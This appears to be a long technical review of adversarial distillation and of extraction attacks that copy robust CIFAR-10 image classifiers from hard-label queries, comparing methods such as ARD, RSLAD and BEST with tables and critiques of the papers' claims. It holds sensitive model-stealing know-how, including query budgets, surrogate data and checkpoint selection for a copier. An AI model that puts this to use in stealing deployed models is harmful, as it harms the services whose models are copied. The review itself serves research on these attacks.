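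Goldblum and colleagues also found that students could be more robust than their teachers. A ResNet-18 student reached 51.21 per cent robust accuracy, compared with 44.46 per cent for its ResNet-18 teacher. But the teacher was far less robust than Rice and colleagues' early-stopped ResNet-18.

Zi and colleagues compared the methods using a more robust teacher, a 34-layer Wide ResNet trained with TRADES that had 53.08 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack. These are their CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18 students, again under AutoAttack:

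| Method | Robust, best | Robust, final | Gap | Clean, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 45.83 | 43.64 | 2.19 | 84.44 |
| TRADES | 49.23 | 49.27 | −0.04 | 82.20 |
| ARD | 49.19 | 48.90 | 0.29 | 84.23 |
| IAD | 49.10 | 48.48 | 0.62 | 83.90 |
| RSLAD | 51.49 | 51.32 | 0.17 | 83.33 |

All three students came close to their teacher's robustness, and their own robustness hardly declined. The gaps are not strictly comparable, because Zi and colleagues kept the original training schedules of plain adversarial training, TRADES and ARD. The usual TRADES schedule stops near the peak. RSLAD trained for 300 epochs and ARD for 200. Extending ARD to 300 raised its robust accuracy to 49.70 per cent, so the extra epochs explain only a small part of RSLAD's lead.

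The content of the soft labels mattered as well as their softness. When Zi and colleagues ran RSLAD with smoothed hard labels instead of a teacher's soft labels, the best accuracy was 47.88 per cent and the gap was 3.96 points. With labels from a non-robust teacher, the best accuracy was 42.87 per cent.

### Teachers that become less reliable

Zhu and colleagues found that the teacher's accuracy on the student's adversarial examples kept falling throughout the student's training. Early on, the student is easy to fool, and changes that fool it often leave the teacher's answer correct. As the student becomes more robust, fooling it takes stronger changes, and more of these also fool the teacher, which never trained on these examples.

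One method divides the training images into three groups. If the teacher classifies both the unaltered and the altered image correctly, the student should follow the teacher. If the teacher is correct only on the unaltered image, the student should rely partly on its own prediction, and if the teacher is wrong on both, entirely on its own prediction. During training, images moved from the first group to the second.

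IAD implements this only loosely. When the probability that the teacher assigns to the correct class on the altered image falls from 0.9 to 0.1, γ rises only from 0.01 to 0.21. In IAD-I, the teacher's term always has its full weight of 1, even when the teacher misclassifies the unaltered image.

IAD-I's gains over ARD were small. With ResNet-18 as both teacher and student, and a teacher from PGD training, IAD-I reached 48.66 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 48.05 for ARD. With a TRADES teacher, the figures were 50.17 and 49.92 per cent. Zi and colleagues, who used a larger teacher, got slightly worse results from IAD than from ARD.

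In ARD and RSLAD, the teacher labels only unaltered images, so its mistakes on altered images can't enter the labels. Those mistakes matter more in IAD-II and in any extraction that queries the victim model with altered images. When Goldblum and colleagues had the teacher label the altered images in ARD, both clean and robust accuracy fell.

### Stronger teachers, worse students

Zi and colleagues trained ResNet-18 students with six teachers of increasing size. The students' robustness rose with teacher size up to the 34-layer Wide ResNet, then fell. The researchers attributed the fall to the largest teachers being too complex for a small student to learn from.

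Size was a poor explanation. In *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2025) used RSLAD to train ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10 with teachers from RobustBench. They measured robust accuracy under AutoAttack and the gap under 20-step PGD.

| Teacher | Layers | Teacher, robust | Student, robust | Student's gap | Examples that transfer |
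|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Lee | 34 | 56.94 | 52.21 | 0.15 | 98% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | 70 | 64.20 | 50.94 | 0.20 | 68% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 94 | 73.71 | 44.07 | 5.44 | 20% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 28 | 63.38 | 41.08 | 7.01 | 15% |

The smallest teacher in this group produced the worst student. The least robust teacher produced the best one.

The two teachers whose students declined were very confident in the correct class, even on images altered to fool the student, so their soft labels were close to hard labels. Their students ended up about as robust as networks from plain adversarial training, at around 42 per cent. Gowal, Rebuffi and their colleagues all trained on generated images, so generated images alone don't make a teacher overconfident.

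Lee and Chung varied confidence without changing the teacher by mixing increasing amounts of the correct hard label into the soft labels from Rebuffi and colleagues' network. This steadily increased the student's adversarial variance, a measure of how much its predictions under attack depend on the particular training set. Students with higher variance also had larger gaps. Mixing in the correct label changes the soft labels' content as well as their confidence, but the experiment is still better evidence than a comparison between unrelated teachers.

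The table's last column gives the share of the student's adversarial training examples that also make the teacher less confident. This share was high for robust students, which seems to conflict with IAD, in which the student relies less on the teacher when the teacher is less confident. But a teacher can become less confident and still be right, and its uncertainty may be useful to the student.

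IAD's safeguard also has little effect when the teacher is overconfident, because T_y(x′) is then close to 1 and γ close to 0, which makes IAD-I almost the same as ARD. Lee and Chung's own method, SAAD, gives more weight to examples that transfer, which is roughly the opposite of what IAD does, and they report consistent gains under AutoAttack.

The student's robustness also depends on when the teacher stopped training. Maroto, Ortiz-Jiménez and Frossard (2022), in *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness*, found a stopping point for the teacher that made the student most robust, both with their own method and with RSLAD.

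### A theory of why robust teachers fail

Lee and Chung (2026) trace the problem to training images that the teacher can classify robustly but the student can't. Their setup has two classes, and each training image contains one of two patterns, u or v, that reveal its class. The student can detect u but is built so that it can't detect v. A "bad" teacher detects both patterns and gives one class a probability close to 1 for every image. A "good" teacher can't detect v either, so it gives each class a probability of 0.5 for images that contain v.

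Let p be the probability that the teacher gives the correct class, and q the student's probability for it on the attacked image. The slope of the student's loss with respect to its score for the correct class is

$$q-p$$

On an image with pattern v, the student starts near q = 0.5. With a good teacher, p is also 0.5, so the slope is zero and training does not push the student's answer either way. With a bad teacher, p is close to 1 and the slope is about −0.5. Training then keeps pushing the score up, which the student can achieve only by memorising the random noise in that particular image. Hard labels have almost the same effect, since they set p to 1.

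Lee and Chung prove that the student learns pattern u with either teacher. With a good teacher, its robust accuracy on new images containing u approaches 100 per cent. With a bad one, it is at most about 50 per cent, as with hard labels, because an attacker can exploit the memorised noise to outweigh u. The guarantee for the good teacher holds for a limited training time, but that time is longer than a student with the bad teacher needs to memorise the noise.

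The proof requires conditions far from those of real image sets. The number of input values per image must be at least on the order of the square of the number of training images. For CIFAR-10 that would be about 2.5 billion values, but its images have 3,072. The theorem also allows only a few images with pattern v, whereas all of Lee and Chung's ResNet-18s failed on about a tenth of CIFAR-10. Their simulation, with 200 training examples and 100 values per patch, doesn't meet the first condition either, yet the two teachers had the predicted effects.

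### Tests on CIFAR-10

At their peak, all 60 ResNet-18s misclassified the same 5,217 images, which Lee and Chung call "robustly unlearnable". They built training sets from images that all 60 had classified correctly, then replaced up to 20 per cent of them with unlearnable ones. As the share of unlearnable images grew, robust test accuracy fell further with plain adversarial training and with Gowal and colleagues' 28-layer teacher, but stayed stable with Chen and Lee's teacher, even at 20 per cent.

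In another test, they shuffled the labels of only the unlearnable images. Plain adversarial training still fitted nearly all of these images, and robust test accuracy declined in the same way as with the correct labels. Shuffling the labels of an equal number of learnable images did much more damage. Correct labels on the unlearnable images therefore seem to help a ResNet-18 very little, as it can fit those images only by memorising them.

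This test also shows that the images are "unlearnable" only for the network at its peak. The network has fitted them by the end of training, so many of them may be among the newly easy images that Yu and colleagues found harmful. Yu and colleagues also found that removing large-loss images did not stop the decline, and this test counts against the explanation that networks never fit those images.

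Lee and Chung also found that in plain adversarial training, about 10.2 per cent of test images withstood attack at the best checkpoint but not at the final one, while 3.3 per cent withstood it only at the final one. The final network still classified over 95 per cent of the newly vulnerable images correctly when they were unaltered.

To test the role of confidence, Lee and Chung compared two teachers across five distillation methods. They measured the entropy of each teacher's predictions on attacked versions of the unlearnable images. Entropy is 0 for complete certainty and 2.30 for an even spread over ten classes. The confident teacher, a 70-layer network from Gowal and colleagues, had an entropy of 0.059, about the same as giving one class a probability of 99 per cent. The uncertain teacher, a wider network from Chen and Lee, had an entropy of 1.882, about the same as an even spread over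 six or seven classes. The teachers' accuracies under AutoAttack were 66.10 and 57.71 per cent respectively.

| Method | Gap, confident teacher | Gap, uncertain teacher | Final AutoAttack, confident teacher | Final AutoAttack, uncertain teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | 8.04 | 0.40 | 40.07 | 49.62 |
| IAD | 7.62 | 0.71 | 40.49 | 48.66 |
| RSLAD | 7.42 | 0.31 | 38.40 | 49.86 |
| AdaAD | 8.03 | 0.50 | 40.51 | 52.08 |
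| IGDM | 5.06 | 0.71 | 43.91 | 52.73 |

(AdaAD uses the teacher when making adversarial examples, and IGDM also passes on information about the teacher's gradients.)

The teacher mattered far more than the method. The average gap between peak and final accuracy was 7.23 points with the confident teacher and 0.53 with the uncertain one. Early stopping would recover only part of the difference in final accuracy between the two groups of students. If the gaps are for 20-step PGD, like the final accuracies beside them in the paper, the students' average peaks were about 49.7 per cent with the confident teacher and 55.5 per cent with the uncertain one.

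Two teachers can differ in many ways besides confidence, so Lee and Chung also compared 19 published networks as teachers. A teacher's entropy on the unlearnable images had a correlation above 0.9 with its student's final robust accuracy. The teacher's own robust accuracy did not predict the student's. A trainer can measure this entropy before distilling, using one adversarially trained network to identify the unlearnable images.

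The perturbation limit affected the results much as the theory suggests. At 2/255, only 38 images were unlearnable for every ResNet-18, and the students of four teachers scored within 2 points of one another. At 8/255, the scores ranged from 41.85 to 55.47 per cent, a spread of 13.6 points.

### What carries over to extraction

These results suggest that a highly robust victim model could be hard to copy robustly if it is also very confident. They also suggest that returning only hard labels would make robust copying harder, because hard labels hide the victim's uncertainty. The robustness of an extracted model trained on hard labels should then decline much as it does in plain adversarial training.

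Soft labels may not be enough if the service rounds them. Goldblum and colleagues used a temperature of 30 on CIFAR-10, which gives a class with a probability of one in a million about 63 per cent as much weight as a class with a probability near 1. If the service rounds the small probability to zero, the copier can't recover it.

A copier could run RSLAD without any correct labels. ARD and IAD use the correct label in their attacks, so a copier would have to substitute the victim model's top class, which is sometimes wrong.

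Distillation with the original images can't show how a shortage of images affects the student, because the students above trained on up to 50,000 photographs. In the experiments with generated images, the gap depended strongly on how many different images the network trained on, so a student with only 5,000 might memorise them even if its teacher's predictions are uncertain.

It also cannot show how the victim model's answers change on unfamiliar images. The teacher has already trained on the photographs it labels for the student, and is probably more confident about them than it would be about new ones. On surrogate data, it might be less confident, which could reduce the decline, or it might give wrong answers. Separating these effects requires experiments that vary the images with the same victim model.

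## Extraction of a robust classifier with 5,000 images

Li and colleagues copied a robust classifier using 5,000 photographs it had never trained on. For each query, they used only the classifier's top class. They adapted ARD, IAD and RSLAD to these conditions, and all three resulting copies peaked at about 30 per cent robust accuracy, then lost roughly a third of it by the end of training. The copy made with their own method, BEST, reached the same peak and maintained it.

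### The victim model and the copier's resources

The victim model is a ResNet-18 that Li and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with PGD. Its clean accuracy is 82.92 per cent. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, its robust accuracy is 51.62 per cent under 20-step PGD and 47.90 per cent under AutoAttack. Li and colleagues mainly measure robustness with 20-step PGD, so the robust accuracies below are for that attack unless otherwise noted.

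The researchers split the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in half. The copier used one half as surrogate data, and the researchers tested the copies on the other. The copier didn't know the victim model's architecture or training method, and in the main comparison it received only hard labels.

In principle, this kind of extraction needs only images of the same kinds of objects that the victim model classifies. But the CIFAR-10 test images come from the same source as the victim model's training images, so they are better surrogate data than most real attackers could get.

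The copier also starts from a network that someone else has trained on Tiny-ImageNet, a larger set of small photographs. This ordinary training gave the network useful features but no robustness. Without it, the best copy made with BEST fell from 71.24 to 60.84 per cent clean accuracy and from 29.88 to 21.56 per cent robust accuracy, so images outside the 5,000 clearly contributed considerably to the copy's performance. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) argue in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* that earlier work on extraction overlooked the advantage of pre-trained networks.

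Training lasted 200 epochs, with learning rate cuts at epochs 100 and 150, as in the main run by Rice and colleagues. With batches of 128, an epoch has only 40 updates instead of 391, but training still uses each image 200 times. Each time, the copier randomly crops, flips and rotates the image and adds noise.

### Why clean queries copy accuracy but not robustness

The simplest extraction method, which Li and colleagues call Vanilla, sends the photographs to the victim model without adversarial changes and uses standard training to fit the copy to the victim's answers. The final copy had 74.12 per cent clean accuracy, nearly nine-tenths of the victim model's, and 3.22 per cent robust accuracy.

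Suppose images lie along a line from 0 to 1, and the victim model labels those below 0.5 "cat" and those above it "dog". The copier has a photograph of a cat at 0.2 and one of a dog at 0.8. Any copy that switches from "cat" to "dog" between these two points gives both photographs the same labels as the victim. If an attacker can move an image by 0.2, the victim still labels both photographs correctly. A copy that switches at 0.25 doesn't, because the attacker can move the cat to 0.4. To rule out this copy, the copier has to query the victim at a point between the photographs. A label of "cat" at 0.4 would be enough.

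A CIFAR-10 image can vary along 3,072 dimensions, and ordinary training usually leaves a decision boundary close to the image in some directions. Hard labels on unaltered images contain no information that would correct this.

Li and colleagues go further, stating that no one can train a robust model from clean samples alone. Goldblum and colleagues found a partial exception in their distillation experiments, where one student that matched a robust teacher on clean images inherited much of its robustness. But that student had 50,000 images and the teacher's full probabilities.

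Altering the images before sending them to the victim model doesn't always make the copy more robust. CloudLeak, an earlier extraction method, generates adversarial examples once, against a local network, and trains the copy on the victim model's outputs for them. Its copies were about as accurate, and as vulnerable to adversarial examples, as those trained with clean queries. Li and colleagues explain that CloudLeak's images transfer poorly to the victim model, so they are effectively clean samples. The images also stay the same as the copy changes during training, so they don't target its new weaknesses.

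JBDA (Jacobian-based dataset augmentation) creates new images while the copy trains. It alters each image with a step much like FGSM, using the copy's gradients, then queries the victim model with the result, trains the copy on the answer and repeats. JBDA was designed to produce a copy on which an attacker could prepare adversarial examples that would also fool the victim model. Such a copy needs decision boundaries similar to the victim's, but it does not need to be robust itself. The JBDA copy's robust accuracy peaked at 16.48 per cent and ended at 13.24 per cent.

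### Uncertain examples

BEST, short for Boundary Entropy Searching Thief, asks the victim model about images on which the copy can't decide. Li and colleagues call an image a δ-uncertain example if

$$\max_k f(x)_k-\min_k f(x)_k\le\delta$$

where f(x)_k is the probability that the model gives to class k. If the highest of ten probabilities is 0.12 and the lowest is 0.09, the image is uncertain for δ = 0.03. Every image qualifies for δ = 1, so the definition means something only when δ is small.

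In the notation used for adversarial training, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\;L\big(f_\theta(x^{*}),\,V(x^{*})\big),\qquad x^{*}=\arg\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\Big(\max_k f_\theta(x')_k-\min_k f_\theta(x')_k\Big)$$

where f_θ is the copy and V(x*) is the victim model's top class for the altered image. Both problems are minimizations. The inner one looks for the permitted change that leaves the copy least certain, and the outer one trains the copy to give the victim model's answer there.

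For each batch of 128 photographs, the copier does the following:

1. Augment the photographs and add a little random noise.
2. Take ten steps of 2/255, staying within 8/255 of the photograph, in the direction that brings the copy's probabilities closer to 0.1 each. The measure of closeness is the KL divergence, which takes all ten probabilities into account.
3. Send the altered images to the victim model and record its top class for each.
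4. Update the copy on these images and answers with the cross-entropy loss.

Only the copy's gradients are needed, which the copier always has.

Suppose the copy gives a photograph of a cat a probability of 0.9 for "cat", and the search finds an altered version for which it gives every class about 0.1. If the victim model still classifies that version as "cat", the update raises the copy's probability of "cat" for it, which pushes the copy's boundary away from the photograph. If the victim model classifies it as "dog", the victim's boundary must be closer to the photograph than the altered version is, and the update moves the copy's boundary closer too. Standard adversarial training never makes the second correction, because it keeps the original label however the image changes.

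A control experiment supports the claim that BEST copies robustness from the victim model rather than creating it. When Li and colleagues used BEST on a victim model with ordinary training, the copy inherited the victim's clean accuracy and lack of robustness. With ARD, by contrast, even a teacher with no robustness produced a fairly robust student.

### Why uncertain examples might reduce overfitting

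Li and colleagues argue that adversarial examples contain features that a model associates very confidently with one class, and that training on these features lowers clean accuracy and causes robust overfitting. A model's prediction for an uncertain example favours no class, so the example should lack these features but still lie close to the decision boundary.

Their evidence for the causal claim is thin. For the link with overfitting they cite Rice and colleagues, who documented the decline but did not trace it to features of this kind. They also point out that the decline occurred with the methods that use adversarial examples and not with BEST. But those methods differ from BEST in other ways too. Notably, ARD and RSLAD use the victim model's output for the unaltered photograph.

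Separate work on adversarial training makes the general idea more plausible, though it did not test BEST. In *Generating Less Certain Adversarial Examples Improves Robust Generalization*, Zhang, Backes and Zhang (2023) suggest that overconfidence could cause robust overfitting. They observed that models which stay robust on new images tend to generate adversarial examples with more evenly spread predicted labels.

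The experiments on training examples suggest another explanation, which is that the copy may never fit any photograph closely because BEST makes a new set of difficult images in every epoch. Yu and colleagues prevented most of the decline by keeping the loss on each training image from getting small, and a minimum of 1.5 worked best. If the copy gives every class a probability of 0.1, its cross-entropy loss is 2.30, well above that minimum, whatever the victim model's output. The loss will often be lower than 2.30, since a change of 8/255 won't always make a confident copy completely uncertain. The copy's accuracy on its own query images would help to test this explanation, but the published tables cover only test images.

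New outputs from the victim model could also help, because they fit the altered image better than the old label does. They can't be enough on their own, since JBDA also uses new outputs and still lost a fifth of its peak robust accuracy.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack*, ran a comparison that partly separates the images from the answers. They queried a CIFAR-10 victim model with half of the CIFAR-100 test set and trained ResNet-18 copies on hard labels:

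| Training images | Victim model answers for | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | Unaltered image | 34.22 | 22.58 |
| Adversarial examples | Altered image | 34.76 | 20.32 |
| Uncertain examples | Altered image | 43.98 | 15.78 |

On these photographs, asking about the altered image made little difference to clean accuracy, while switching to uncertain examples raised it by 9 points and lowered robust accuracy by 4.5 points. Asking about the altered image helped far more when the same team used generated images. Yuan and colleagues don't compare best and final checkpoints, so the experiment can't show which change reduces overfitting.

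They attribute the lower robustness to the search pushing all the probabilities towards equality, which moves images to the place where every class meets. The copier then learns little about other parts of the boundary, such as the long stretch between cats and dogs. They propose maximising the entropy of the copy's prediction instead, so that an image can settle between two or three similar classes.

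As both papers write the formula, however, these are the same search. The KL divergence of ten probabilities p from an even spread is

$$\sum_k p_k\ln\frac{p_k}{1/10}=\ln 10-H(p)$$

where H(p) is the entropy, so lowering one raises the other by the same amount. Yuan and colleagues did see the two kinds of image end up in different places in a two-dimensional example. Perhaps their program calculated the divergence with its two arguments swapped, which heavily penalises any class with a probability near zero. Removing the limit on the size of the change mattered more in their tests than the choice of objective. With a small network, MobileNetV2, it raised robust accuracy from 15.90 to 18.98 per cent for the entropy version.

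### Best and final copies

The table shows Li and colleagues' main results for ResNet-18 copies trained on hard labels. All figures are percentages except the gap, which is in percentage points.

| Method | Robust, best | Robust, final | Gap | Clean, best | Clean, final | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 5.26 | 3.22 | 2.04 | 58.74 | 74.12 | 3.70 | 1.92 |
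| JBDA | 16.48 | 13.24 | 3.24 | 64.20 | 63.96 | 15.42 | 12.08 |
| ARD | 29.98 | 19.36 | 10.62 | 57.82 | 51.86 | 27.94 | 18.38 |
| IAD | 30.04 | 20.44 | 9.60 | 55.10 | 52.86 | 28.08 | 19.34 |
| RSLAD | 30.10 | 21.96 | 8.14 | 54.72 | 53.44 | 28.18 | 21.08 |
| BEST | 29.88 | 29.76 | 0.12 | 71.24 | 71.50 | 29.20 | 29.12 |

At their best checkpoints, ARD, IAD, RSLAD and BEST have robust accuracies within 0.22 points of one another under PGD, or 11 images out of 5,000. BEST leads by about a point under AutoAttack. If the copier stops training at the best checkpoint, BEST therefore adds little or no robustness over the three distillation methods, but it adds at least 13 points of clean accuracy.

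BEST's high clean accuracy also hides how often the attack overturns its correct answers. The victim model's correct answers withstand the attack 62 per cent of the time, compared with 52 to 55 per cent for the best copies from the distillation methods and 42 per cent for BEST. BEST matches the distilled copies' robust accuracy because it classifies more clean images correctly, but its decision boundaries are closer to those images.

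The decline looks similar to the one in ordinary adversarial training, where robust accuracy peaks around the first learning rate cut. Li and colleagues report that the copies were most robust around the same point, after about 100 epochs of queries. But the losses were proportionally larger. ARD lost 35 per cent of its peak robust accuracy, compared with about 14 per cent in the main CIFAR-10 run by Rice and colleagues.

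A 6-point fall in clean accuracy accounts for more than half of ARD's decline in robust accuracy. The rest was a loss of robustness in the narrower sense, meaning that the attack could overturn correct answers it couldn't overturn before. RSLAD's clean accuracy fell by only 1.3 points, so nearly all of its 8-point decline in robust accuracy was this second kind of loss.

ARD is also the method in the table closest to plain adversarial training on the victim model's answers. With hard labels, Li and colleagues replaced the KL divergence in the distillation methods with cross-entropy, so the copy no longer learns from the victim model's uncertainty. ARD then mostly trains the copy to predict the victim model's top class on adversarial examples made against the copy. With soft labels and all 50,000 training images, Zi and colleagues had measured a gap of only 0.29 points for ARD under AutoAttack.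 The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell whether the labels or the number of images explains the different results.

Yuan and colleagues ran BEST again on a nearly identical victim model. Their copy had 67.31 per cent clean accuracy and 27.48 per cent robust accuracy, about 4 and 2 points lower than in the original study. This is reasonable confirmation of how good BEST's copies are, though again not of the missing decline. (They also list 28.33 per cent under AutoAttack, above their figure of 27.27 for 100-step PGD. This is probably a misprint, as it repeats the number in the next column.)

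### Other networks and CIFAR-100

BEST's advantage depends on the network that the copier trains. Li and colleagues tried four architectures against the same victim model:

| Copy | ARD, best | ARD, final | BEST, best | BEST, final | ARD, clean final | BEST, clean final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 29.98 | 19.36 | 29.88 | 29.76 | 51.86 | 71.50 |
| Wide ResNet | 33.90 | 26.16 | 31.90 | 31.24 | 59.76 | 73.40 |
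| VGG | 30.64 | 27.02 | 27.54 | 25.42 | 46.50 | 66.34 |
| MobileNetV2 | 32.58 | 26.82 | 26.52 | 24.74 | 56.46 | 68.70 |

With VGG and MobileNetV2, ARD's copy was more robust than BEST's, even after ARD's declined. Under AutoAttack, the final VGG copies were equally robust, and ARD's MobileNetV2 copy was still 1.2 points ahead. The robust accuracy of BEST's copies also fell by about 2 points on these two networks, so BEST doesn't always eliminate robust overfitting. Li and colleagues' claim that BEST outperforms existing attacks across datasets and architectures doesn't hold for robust accuracy on these four networks. BEST's final copies did have higher clean accuracy and smaller gaps than those from JBDA and the three distillation methods. Vanilla's final copies had higher clean accuracy than BEST's on all four networks, but little robustness.

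ResNet-18 copies showed the same pattern on CIFAR-100, but to a lesser degree. Robust accuracy fell from 14.80 to 11.42 per cent with ARD and from 14.26 to 13.72 per cent with BEST. BEST's final clean accuracy was 13 percentage points higher than ARD's.

A more robust victim model didn't produce a more robust copy. When Li and colleagues replaced the ResNet-18 victim with a Wide ResNet that had 53.68 per cent robust accuracy, the robust accuracy of the best copy made with BEST fell from 29.88 to 26.58 per cent. Stronger teachers also produced worse students in the distillation results, but that was usually attributed to the teacher's overconfident probabilities, which the copier can't see when it receives only hard labels.

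### Extraction followed by adversarial training

A copier could also extract an ordinary copy first and make it robust afterwards. Li and colleagues tested this by running PGD adversarial training on copies made with each of the other methods. They report only 20-step PGD results for these runs.

| Method | Robust, best | Robust, final | Gap | Clean, best | Clean, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
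| Vanilla + adversarial training | 30.38 | 23.41 | 6.97 | 63.54 | 68.58 |
| JBDA + adversarial training | 32.92 | 24.62 | 8.30 | 61.96 | 68.00 |
| ARD + adversarial training | 29.74 | 25.58 | 4.16 | 60.46 | 67.16 |
| IAD + adversarial training | 29.12 | 25.50 | 3.62 | 61.44 | 65.74 |
| RSLAD + adversarial training | 30.20 | 23.62 | 6.58 | 60.34 | 65.70 |
| BEST | 29.88 | 29.76 | 0.12 | 71.24 | 71.50 |

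Li and colleagues conclude that BEST gives higher clean accuracy and robustness than JBDA followed by adversarial training. This is true at the end of training, but with early stopping, JBDA followed by adversarial training is 3 points more robust than BEST (32.92 against 29.88 per cent) and 9 points lower in clean accuracy. The same combination was also more robust on CIFAR-100 (15.50 against 14.26 per cent).

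JBDA's lead over BEST on CIFAR-10 might disappear under a stronger attack. BEST's best copy loses only 0.7 points when AutoAttack replaces PGD, while the copies from ARD, IAD and RSLAD lose about 2 points and the victim model loses 3.7. If the JBDA copy lost between 2 and 3.7 points, it would score between 29.2 and 30.9 per cent, against 29.2 for BEST.

In all five runs clean accuracy rose while robust accuracy fell, as it does in ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

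The table doesn't show how much the victim model's robustness contributed to that of the copies. Adversarial training produces robustness by itself, so the victim model may have contributed little more than labels for 5,000 images. Repeating the training from the same pre-trained network, with the correct labels in place of the victim model's, would show whether the extraction added anything.

### Self-adaptive training did not prevent the decline

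In their first experiment, Li and colleagues had tried to protect this approach against overfitting with self-adaptive training, which gradually replaces the original labels with the network's own predictions. They tested one version that labelled the photographs with the victim model's answers and trained on them adversarially, and another that extracted a copy with CloudLeak and then fine-tuned it on adversarial examples. Robust accuracy still declined early in training, and clean accuracy suffered.

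This failure is striking because self-adaptive training left a gap of only 0.5 points when Dong, Xu and colleagues used it on the full CIFAR-10 training set. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to the small number of images. That is plausible, since a network can memorise 5,000 photographs much sooner than 50,000. After that, its predictions on them match the original labels, so mixing those predictions into the targets changes nothing.

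The settings for self-adaptive training may also have been unsuitable. Li and colleagues took them from the original paper on the method, which used much larger training sets. The method doesn't change the labels until a set epoch, so it can't prevent a decline that starts earlier. Li and colleagues show the result only as learning curves and don't report trying other settings, so it's too early to say that self-adaptive training can't work with 5,000 images.

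### Choosing a checkpoint

Li and colleagues chose each best checkpoint on the same 5,000 images that they used to report its accuracy. This inflates the reported accuracy of every method, but by far too little to explain gaps of 8 to 10 points, judging by the early-stopping trial by Rice and colleagues. It does matter when comparing the best copies, because many of the differences between them are under a point. Li and colleagues also give a single figure for each setting, with no measure of how much repeated runs would vary.

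A cleaner design was available in *Attackers Can Do Better*, where Oliynyk and colleagues held out 5,000 of each copier's images for validation and measured final accuracy on a separate set of 10,000.

A real copier has no labelled test set, but could set aside, say, 500 of the 5,000 surrogate photographs, record the victim model's answers to them and attack the copy on them after each epoch. At around 30 per cent robust accuracy, the sampling error on 500 images is about 2 points, which is too large to find the exact peak but small enough to notice a fall of 8 or 10 points. About a sixth of the victim model's answers would be wrong, but every checkpoint would be scored against the same answers, so comparisons between checkpoints should still be useful.

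The copier can therefore use early stopping by setting aside a tenth of the training images. It is fairer to compare BEST with other methods at the best checkpoints than at the final ones, and in that comparison its main advantage is clean accuracy. With BEST, the copier also doesn't have to work out when to stop training.

Choosing a checkpoint by robust accuracy alone can select a useless network. In three of the appendix runs, which trained VGG copies on clean queries and soft labels, the "best" checkpoint had clean and robust accuracies of 10.00 per cent, apparently because it gave every image the same class. In one of these runs, the final copy had 76.40 per cent clean accuracy but was not chosen because its robust accuracy was only 1.08 per cent.

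### The number of queries

BEST has to query the target model again for every altered image, so its best copy took about 500,000 queries (5,000 images in each of 100 epochs). When Li and colleagues cut the learning rate earlier and stopped after 80 epochs, or 400,000 queries, clean accuracy fell from 71.24 to 68.50 per cent and robust accuracy from 29.88 to 27.02 per cent. They don't consider the number of queries a serious obstacle, because commercial services offer some for free. They quote 5,000 free images a month for Amazon's service, and at that rate a single account would need more than eight years to make 500,000 queries.

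In these experiments, the other methods also sent newly augmented images in every epoch. With ARD and RSLAD, a copier could store one answer per photograph and reuse it, which would need only 5,000 queries. Some of the stored answers might not fit the augmented images, so accuracy might drop. If it did not, ARD would match BEST's best robust accuracy with a hundredth of the queries, and BEST's additional queries would yield 13 more points of clean accuracy.

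### What the robust accuracy figures measure

The appendix defines robust accuracy as the chance that an extracted model's prediction stays the same under attack, whether or not that prediction is correct. By this definition, a network that assigns every image to the same class would score 100 per cent.

The collapsed VGG copies scored 10.00, the percentage of images that a collapsed network classifies correctly. The tables therefore seem to show the percentage of correct answers under attack, which is the usual definition, and the formula is probably a mistake. If so, the figures can be compared with PGD results from other studies, allowing for the smaller test set of 5,000 images.

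## Extraction experiments that vary the labels and the images

A copy of a robust classifier can lose robustness late in training even if the original did not. In experiments by Li and colleagues, the size of this drop varied widely with the copier's choice of labels, augmentation and network, and less with which model was copied. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from how the copy is trained.

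### Two meanings of "inherit"

A copy could develop robust overfitting in two ways. It could learn the victim model's errors from the labels. For example, an overfitted victim may label certain dogs "cat", and a copy trained on those labels would learn to do the same. Alternatively, 200 epochs of adversarial training on a few thousand photographs might cause robust overfitting in the copy whichever model supplied the labels.

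The victim model in the main experiments probably hadn't overfitted much. Its robust accuracy of 51.62 per cent under 20-step PGD is close to that of the best checkpoints of similar ResNet-18s in other studies (52 to 53 per cent) and well above that of their final checkpoints (about 44 per cent).

The copies did repeat many of the victim model's errors. The best copy made with BEST gave the same answer as the victim model on 82.12 per cent of the test images but was right on only 71.24 per cent, so the two gave the same wrong answer on at least 10.88 per cent. Since the victim model was wrong on 17.08 per cent, the copy repeated at least about 64 per cent of its errors. Yet this copy's robust accuracy hardly declined, so a copy can learn most of a victim model's errors without overfitting.

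Oliynyk and colleagues found that copies of ordinary classifiers repeat fewer of their victims' errors. Even with 45,000 of the original training images, their copies matched 95 to 98 per cent of the victims' correct answers on test images but only 21 to 51 per cent of the wrong ones. Perhaps robust networks make more of their errors on images that resemble the wrong class, which would make those errors easier to learn.

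The copies mostly agreed with the victim model less as training went on, whereas agreement should have risen if they declined because they were learning its errors. ARD's copy agreed with the victim on 65.86 per cent of unaltered test images at the best checkpoint and 58.18 per cent at the end. Li and colleagues ran ARD, IAD and RSLAD with hard labels on every combination of four victim models and four copy architectures. Agreement fell between the best and final checkpoints in 36 of these 48 runs and never rose by more than about 4 points. Li and colleagues don't report agreement on attacked images, which would be a more direct test.

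In the same 48 runs, the average best-to-final gap varied less with the victim model than with the copy's architecture. The victim models were a ResNet-18 and a Wide ResNet, each trained once with PGD and once with TRADES. Averaged over methods and copy architectures, the gap ranged from 6.7 points for the ResNet-18 trained with TRADES to 9.6 for the Wide ResNet trained with PGD. Averaged over methods and victim models, it ranged from 3.3 points for VGG copies to 13.4 for Wide ResNet copies.

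A direct test would be to copy the same victim model twice, once from its best checkpoint and once from its final one. Neither Li and colleagues nor Yuan and colleagues did this. The closest evidence comes from distillation, where Lee and Chung found that soft labels from an overfitted network made the student's decline worse. A victim model that returns probabilities could pass on some of its overfitting in the same way. Hard labels show only changes in the victim's top class, not its overconfidence.

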